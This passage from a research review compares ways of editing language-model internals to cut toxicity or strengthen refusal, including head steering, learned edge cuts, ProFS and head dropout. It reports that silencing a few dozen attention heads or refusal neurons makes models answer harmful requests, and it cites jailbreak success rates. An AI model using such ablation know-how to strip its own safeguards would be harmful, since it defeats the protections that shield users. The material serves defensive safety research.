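The edit helped in most languages but made Llama slightly worse in Hebrew, and it left 60% of the unsafe replies in Bengali. On Liang and colleagues' tests of mathematics and general knowledge, both models scored about as well as before the edit. These scores make a general loss of ability unlikely, but they don't rule out broken replies to harmful requests.

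Only one of these studies focuses on attention, and it is about refusal. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a small set of units in attention layers that English shares with other languages. Disabling these units in Qwen3-8B raised the success rate of attacks in other languages from 18.1% to 27.6%, while disabling random units raised it only to 18.4%. So some attention components affect safety across languages, but languages with less training text share fewer of them.

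Refusal directions, which researchers use to make a model refuse more or less often, also transfer unevenly between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended earlier tests to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages in which the model was already at least partly safe worked broadly, while those from languages in which it was least safe did not work reliably in any language.

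### What this means for head edits

Steering attention heads involves a similar trade-off, and in Mistral-7B fluency dropped abruptly. When Wang and colleagues steered ten heads at normal strength, toxicity and fluency barely changed. With 18 heads, toxicity came close to zero, but the fluency rating fell to 0.30. Qwen-7B stayed fluent even with 72 heads steered at double strength, but its toxicity score fell only from 0.456 to 0.439.

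DINM's specific failures may not occur with head edits, because DINM edits feed-forward weights. The 18-head edit also raised Mistral's perplexity sharply. If the original model scored the output, as Wang and colleagues' description suggests, the increase points to gibberish rather than repetitive loops, which would tend to lower perplexity. Dong and colleagues' repetition detector might therefore miss much of the damage from head edits.

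Combined head edits would also behave differently from a sequence of weight edits. Fixed steering vectors add up, so their order doesn't matter. But ten perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one about 3.2 times as long as each of them, which pushes the head's output much further from normal than a single vector would. If a developer inverts a head to reduce insults and later inverts the same head to reduce threats, the second inversion cancels the first. None of the three head-editing studies reports a test of several edits together.

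The Mistral heads and the CausalDetox heads were selected using English data, and Wang and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to other languages. *Focusing on Language* (2025) reports that disabling the heads most specific to a language usually raises perplexity most in that language. A search based on English text could pick heads that matter mainly for English and leave toxicity in other languages unchanged.

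The strength of a steering vector may also need adjusting for each language. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that vectors made for well-represented languages can be too large for others and make the text collapse. CausalDetox scales each vector by how much the head's output varies in English. If the output varied half as much in Bengali, a vector at normal strength would be as large relative to that variation as a double-strength vector is in English, and double strength damaged LLaMA-3-8B's English text. This is a prediction, since nobody has tested the edit in Bengali.

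### The minimum set of measurements

To show that an edit robustly removes toxicity, researchers need to measure toxicity scores and text quality, check whether the model can still produce toxic text, and test it with adversarial prompts. They need further tests to show that edits work for several behaviours or languages.

| Claim | Measurements to report |
|---|---|
| The edit reduces toxicity | Average and worst-case toxicity from at least two classifiers, on prompts that played no part in choosing or tuning the edit |
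| The reduction is not pseudo-detoxification | Counts of toxic, readable non-toxic and broken outputs; perplexity on ordinary text, including text after a toxic passage; blind human reading for both toxicity and quality |
| The chosen heads matter | The same edit at several random sets of heads, with the range of results |
| The result does not depend on one lucky setting | Results at several strengths and numbers of heads |
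| Other components do not restore the toxicity | Every component's contribution to toxic words before and after the edit |
| The edited model lacks the capacity | Toxicity after brief retraining, compared with the original model after the same retraining |
| The edit withstands hostile prompts | Attacks optimised on the edited model, with the search budget |
| Several edits work together | Results for every target behaviour after each edit, in more than one order |
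| The edit works in other languages | Toxicity and quality in each language, the share of replies in the prompt's language, and prompts that native speakers wrote |

Results vary between random sets of heads, so their range should be reported. In the eight-head edit by Basile and colleagues, editing the selected heads reduced toxic outputs on the web prompts to 0.83 of the normal number, while the middle half of the random sets gave between 0.94 and 1.13. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but the number of held-out toxic words did not fall, so reporting only one of the two measures would have been misleading.

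Native prompts matter because translated ones can miss abuse specific to a culture. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls for benchmarks that go beyond translated English and warns that detoxification can suppress legitimate dialect and talk about identity.

Each test also needs enough outputs to support the claim. If a model gives no toxic replies to 100 independent prompts, its true rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no toxic replies.

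## Edits that cover several pathways at once

Editing attention heads can reduce toxicity less than hoped because other components also produce toxic words or compensate for the missing heads. Editing several components together might solve both problems, but broader edits have not always worked better. In one study, editing ten layers of GPT-2 cut toxicity by almost half, while editing all 24 did not reduce it.

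### Twelve cuts in GPT-2

In *Circuit Breaking*, their 2023 study, Li, Davies and Nadeau cut connections between components instead of editing whole heads. Their graph of GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes, and an edge joins every pair except heads in the same layer, which can't read each other's output. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, the number of edges is

$$\frac{158 \times 157}{2} - 12 \times \frac{12 \times 11}{2} = 11{,}611$$

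To choose which edges to cut, the researchers gave each one a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If a component outputs $v$, the component at the other end of the edge receives

$$w v + (1-w)\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the replacement value, either zero or the first component's average output. Every weight starts at 1, which is the unedited model. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda \times (\text{amount cut})$$

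The first loss measures how badly the model predicts web text, and the second how badly it predicts abusive posts from the forum 4chan. The researchers raised $\lambda$ during training so that the search would first find cuts that worked and then drop the unnecessary ones. Finally, they rounded each weight to 0 or 1.

This search has an advantage over ranking heads one at a time because both losses come from running the whole network, so they already include any compensation by later components. If the rest of the model could easily compensate for a cut, the cut would bring little benefit and the search would tend to drop it.

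| Version of GPT-2 Small | Toxicity score | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after a toxic passage | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.453 | 4.264 | 4.617 | 4.954 |
| 12 edges set to zero | 0.328 | 4.280 | 4.623 | 5.027 |
| 84 edges set to averages | 0.280 | 4.180 | 4.515 | 4.895 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 4.240 | 7.402 | 11.817 |

Cutting about 0.1% of the edges lowered toxicity by 28% and raised perplexity on web text by less than 2%. Pettyjohn's head edit in the same model reduced toxicity by a similar amount but raised perplexity by 5.2%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but the edge result is still good evidence that a small edit can reduce toxicity without much damage to the model.

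The last column is less encouraging. The researchers' definition of removal requires a high loss on the unwanted text, and only fine-tuning achieved this. The model with 84 cuts predicts toxic text slightly better than the original does. The cuts made the model write less toxic text, but they hardly reduced its ability to predict toxic text written by others.

The researchers tested the cuts on toxic posts that they had held back from training, so the effect does extend to new prompts of the same kind. They report no tests with jailbreaks or optimised suffixes, and no comparison with random cuts. On prompts where the unedited model had scored above 0.9 for toxicity, the 12 cuts lowered the score from 0.944 to 0.567. Part of that fall may be luck, because the researchers picked those prompts for their high scores. If they sampled the model's text at random, a second try would probably score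 lower even without the cuts.

### Why a few cuts can be enough

Cutting twelve edges can't block every route through the model. The graph has 157 routes from input to output that share no edge, one direct and one through each of the 156 heads and feed-forward layers, so blocking them all would take at least 157 cuts.

A small edit could still work if many components promote toxic words only when an earlier component signals that the text is hostile. Suppose 20 late components each raise a slur's logit by 0.15 relative to a neutral word's, for a total of 3, but only when a certain head is active. Suppose also that this head depends on one earlier feed-forward layer. Cutting the connection between that layer and the head would lower the slur's lead by 3 logits, whereas silencing one of the 20 components would lower it by only 0.15.

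All 20 writers would still be intact, however, so if a role-play prompt activated them through some other component, the 3 logits would come back. This kind of cut can therefore work very well on prompts like those used to find it and fail on others.

Li, Davies and Nadeau did not establish what information their 12 edges carry, so this is only one possible explanation. They also caution that an output of zero may act as a strong signal to later components. That probably doesn't fully explain the drop in toxicity, because replacing outputs with their averages also lowered it.

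Localised edits can remove a behaviour much more completely when it is narrow. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the same researchers used 30 examples of one digit to choose 400 of about 38,000 edges to cut. Accuracy on new images of that digit fell from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected by chance, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. But a digit is much easier to define than toxicity, and the network had only one hidden layer.

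### Removing toxic directions from the weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, edited the feed-forward weights in many layers at once. Their method, ProFS, has four steps:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic passages through the model and record a vector for each passage at each layer.
2. Subtract the non-toxic vector in each pair from the toxic one, then remove whatever points along the average non-toxic vector, which mostly reflects common words such as "the".
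3. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences. The researchers kept two per layer in GPT-2 Medium and ten in larger models.
4. Remove those directions from the layer's feed-forward output matrix.

If the directions are $v_1, \dots, v_k$, each of length one, and the matrix is $W$, the last step gives

$$W_{\text{edited}} = \left(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top\right) W$$

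After the ProFS edit, the layer's output has no component along the removed directions, whatever the input. This partly deals with the harmless-looking vectors that Duan and colleagues found, because ProFS removes these directions from every vector in the layer, regardless of the sign of its coefficient.

In GPT-2 Medium, the toxicity score fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, and perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. When the researchers subtracted the paired vectors without removing the average non-toxic direction from the differences, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity more than tripled and the model wrote nonsense.

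The choice of layers mattered a great deal:

| Feed-forward layers edited, out of 24 | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1 to 10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5 to 15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10 to 20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15 to 24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| All | 49.8% | 46.3 |

Editing more of the model helps only if the edit removes a source of toxicity in each place. Duan and colleagues repeated the search for directions in Qwen3-0.6B and found that the top direction favoured obscenities in several middle layers, but words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting" in the last layer. Removing the last layer's top direction would damage the model without making it less toxic. Their own edit therefore uses one set of directions for all layers, chosen by how many toxic words each direction favours.

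ProFS also provides indirect evidence on whether layers compensate for edits to one another. Uppaal and colleagues edited feed-forward layers 11 to 24 one at a time and added up the resulting changes in the probabilities of selected tokens. The sum was close to the change from editing the same layers together. If a later layer had compensated for an edit to an earlier one by writing along the toxic directions, editing both should have had a larger effect than the sum of the separate edits. These layers therefore don't seem to compensate for one another much. The experiment can't show whether the attention heads compensated, because the researchers didn't edit them.

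"Robust" in the paper's title means robust to errors in the training data. When the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs, the edited model's toxicity score rose only from 26.8% to 28.2%. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference vector, which doesn't change the directions that singular value decomposition finds. DPO, by contrast, stopped reducing toxicity when half of its labels were wrong.

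Uppaal and colleagues give only a few sample replies to malicious requests, and these come from a Mistral model edited with general preference data instead of toxicity data. When asked how to build a phishing site, the model told the user they couldn't, then added that they would probably succeed. The requests were also plain questions, not designed to get around the edit.

### Editing both kinds of component together

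ProFS does not edit the outputs of attention heads. Uppaal and colleagues compared it with the 2023 method that steers those outputs away from the effect of a toxic prefix. On GPT-2 Medium, each method removed a little over 40% of the measured toxicity, leaving a score of 27.9% for the attention method and 26.8% for ProFS. Both had little effect on the perplexity of the generated text.

The comparison does not include a model with both edits, which would directly test whether covering more pathways helps. The attention method leaves 58% of the original score and ProFS leaves 56%. If each edit removed the same share of toxicity when combined with the other as it does alone, together they would leave about 33% of the original score, or a score of roughly 16%. A combined score near 27% would suggest that both edits remove the same toxicity, perhaps because the feed-forward layers act on what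 the heads pass to them. A score well below 16% would suggest that attention heads and feed-forward layers compensate for each other when researchers edit only one.

An edit that covers several pathways might not need to cover the whole model. When Beniwal and Singh scored attention and feed-forward layers separately in Llama 3.2, the same five layers, 19 to 23, ranked highest for both.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, cover every component in a simpler way, by editing the final vector just before the unembedding. They collect the model's own toxic continuations and find the tokens whose deletion most reduces a classifier's toxicity score. They then work out which changes to the final vector would most increase those tokens' log-probabilities and reduce these changes to a few main directions. If $P$ projects a vector onto those directions, the model uses

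$$h - \beta P h$$

in place of the final vector $h$, with a strength $\beta$ of at most 1.

Like the unembedding edit EigenShift, this edit acts on the sum of all the components' outputs, so it also covers any components that compensate. It still lowered toxicity in Mistral-7B by only 38%, so unedited components can't be the only reason that toxicity survives. A model can also express toxicity along directions that an edit doesn't target, or along the targeted ones if $\beta$ is below 1.

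Singh and colleagues also applied their edit to models already edited with ProFS or EigenShift, and report that toxicity fell by a further 8% to 20%, a modest improvement.

### Searching again after each edit

Researchers can look for backup components by silencing the ones they have already found and searching again. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They were looking for neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests. A neuron here is a single number in the activations of an attention or feed-forward layer.

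Each round of their search has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether the model will refuse, and keep the roughly 2,000 neurons that best separate refusals from ordinary answers.
2. Set candidates, one at a time, to their average value on safe requests. Keep a neuron if this makes refusal less likely on 250 harmful requests, by more than the same change does in 300 control neurons.
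3. Fix all the confirmed neurons at their safe averages, then repeat the search from the beginning on the altered model.

The first of three rounds found between 38% and 78% of each model's final set of text-safety neurons. The rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 64, 29 and 30 in Gemma-4-31B. Because the third round in Gemma found about as many as the second, a fourth might well have found more.

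Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the neurons found in later rounds as backups that other neurons had masked. Some may instead have ranked too low to be tested earlier, since each round tests only a limited number of candidates. To show that a neuron had been dormant, the researchers would have to compare its effect before and after silencing the others, as Conditional Co-Ablation does for heads. They report only the effect of silencing the full set, so the contribution of the later rounds is unknown.

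The results support localisation in some models but not in others. On directly harmful requests, silencing 48 neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B lowered its refusal rate from 93% to 6%. Silencing 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-9B lowered it only from 98% to 90%, so after three rounds the researchers had not found everything that sustains refusal in that model. Some of the decline may also be a change in wording, because they selected neurons by their effect on stock phrases such as "I cannot".

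When the same researchers searched for neurons that respond to harmful images, they found at most nine per model, and silencing them had no consistent effect on new images. Repeated searching can only work if a behaviour depends on a manageable number of components. If toxicity is spread as widely as the response to images seems to be, more rounds of searching won't help much.

### A proposal for toxic heads

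None of the three head-editing studies used a loop of this kind. Applied to toxic heads, it might work as follows:

1. Collect prompts on which the unedited model gives toxic words a substantial probability, and set half of them aside for testing.
2. Shortlist heads with an existing ranking, such as the matching pursuit of Basile and colleagues or the causal score of Wang and colleagues.
3. Replace each shortlisted head's output with its average on similar non-toxic text. Confirm the head if toxic words lose more probability than they do after the same change to random heads in the same layer.
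4. Keep the confirmed heads silenced, collect new toxic prompts for the altered model and search again. New prompts matter because the remaining toxicity may appear in different contexts.
5. Stop when a round finds no more than chance would produce, or when perplexity or fluency passes a limit set in advance.
6. Test the edits from each round separately and together, first on the held-out prompts and then on attacks optimised against the final model.

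The search should include feed-forward neurons as well as attention heads, because a search limited to heads could finish successfully while the feed-forward layers still made slurs more likely.

This loop can miss heads that substitute for each other. Suppose either of two heads can raise a slur's logit by 2, and each compensates fully when the other is removed. Removing just one leaves the logit unchanged, so the search ends without identifying either. To find them, researchers would also have to remove heads in groups, or train a mask over all the heads at once, as Li, Davies and Nadeau did for edges.

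Edits may also damage the model before they eliminate the toxicity. Masking 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B raised perplexity by 24% but left most of the toxicity in place.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, studied the reverse problem, a behaviour that is too easy to remove. They ranked heads by how much each writes along the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. After they silenced the top 50 of Llama-3's 1,024 heads, the model answered a question about poisoning food that it had previously refused. The top eight heads also wrote less along this direction when the same harmful requests came inside jailbreak prompts.

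Their remedy is attention-head dropout. They trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions. At each training step, they switched off each head with a probability of 0.5 and doubled the output of the rest to keep the expected total the same. The model had to learn to respond safely with a different set of about half its heads each time. They also trained it on its own answers to harmless instructions, with no heads switched off, to protect its other abilities.

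The table shows the percentage of harmful replies under four automated attacks, before and after this training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

Scores on seven standard tests of ability fell by at most 2.5 points, and refusals of harmless requests changed by less than 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues had to silence many more heads to make the models unsafe after training than before, which suggests that the training spread refusal across more heads.

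It is less clear how much of the protection comes from dropout, because Huang and colleagues compare the trained models only with the originals, and extra training on harmful instructions may account for some of the gain. They also do not make clear in the main text whether they reran the attacks on the trained models or reused prompts optimised on the originals, which would be a much easier test.

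Even if the protection is as strong as it looks, it would not show that toxicity can be removed in the same way. Spreading refusal over many heads protects it because an attacker has to disable more of them, but toxicity spread over many components is harder for a developer to remove for the same reason. Refusal also depends on recognising a harmful request. A model that completes a harmless sentence with a slur has received no such request, and a prompt that gets past the refusal still activates the same toxic vectors as before.

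Dropout might still help with detoxification. A developer could switch off heads at random while training a model to prefer non-toxic continuations, so that the correction does not depend on just a few heads. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | What it can change | Effect on the target behaviour | Damage reported | Hardest test reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
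| Learned cuts, Li, Davies and Nadeau | Any connection between components | 62% to 72% of toxicity left | Perplexity from 8% lower to 2% higher | New toxic posts from the same forum |
| ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues | Feed-forward weights in 10 of 24 layers | 56% of toxicity left | Perplexity 9% higher | Standard toxic prompts |
| Repeated search, Li, Zhang and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward neurons | Refusal of directly harmful requests down by 8 to 87 points | Perplexity up to 7% higher | Harmful requests from other datasets |
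| Head dropout, Huang and colleagues | Weights throughout the model | Harmful replies under attack down to between 0% and 21% | Up to 2.5 points on tests of ability | Optimised jailbreaks, possibly reused |

The toxicity figures come from GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which are tiny by current standards. Of the two approaches that target toxicity, only the learned cuts can change both heads and feed-forward layers, and their tests used prompts from the same source as the training data. The study with the hardest prompts edited the model to strengthen refusal rather than to reduce toxicity.

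Other methods, such as IF-GUIDE and the run-time edit by Yang and colleagues, affect more of the model, but even IF-GUIDE did not stop every attack that used an optimised suffix.
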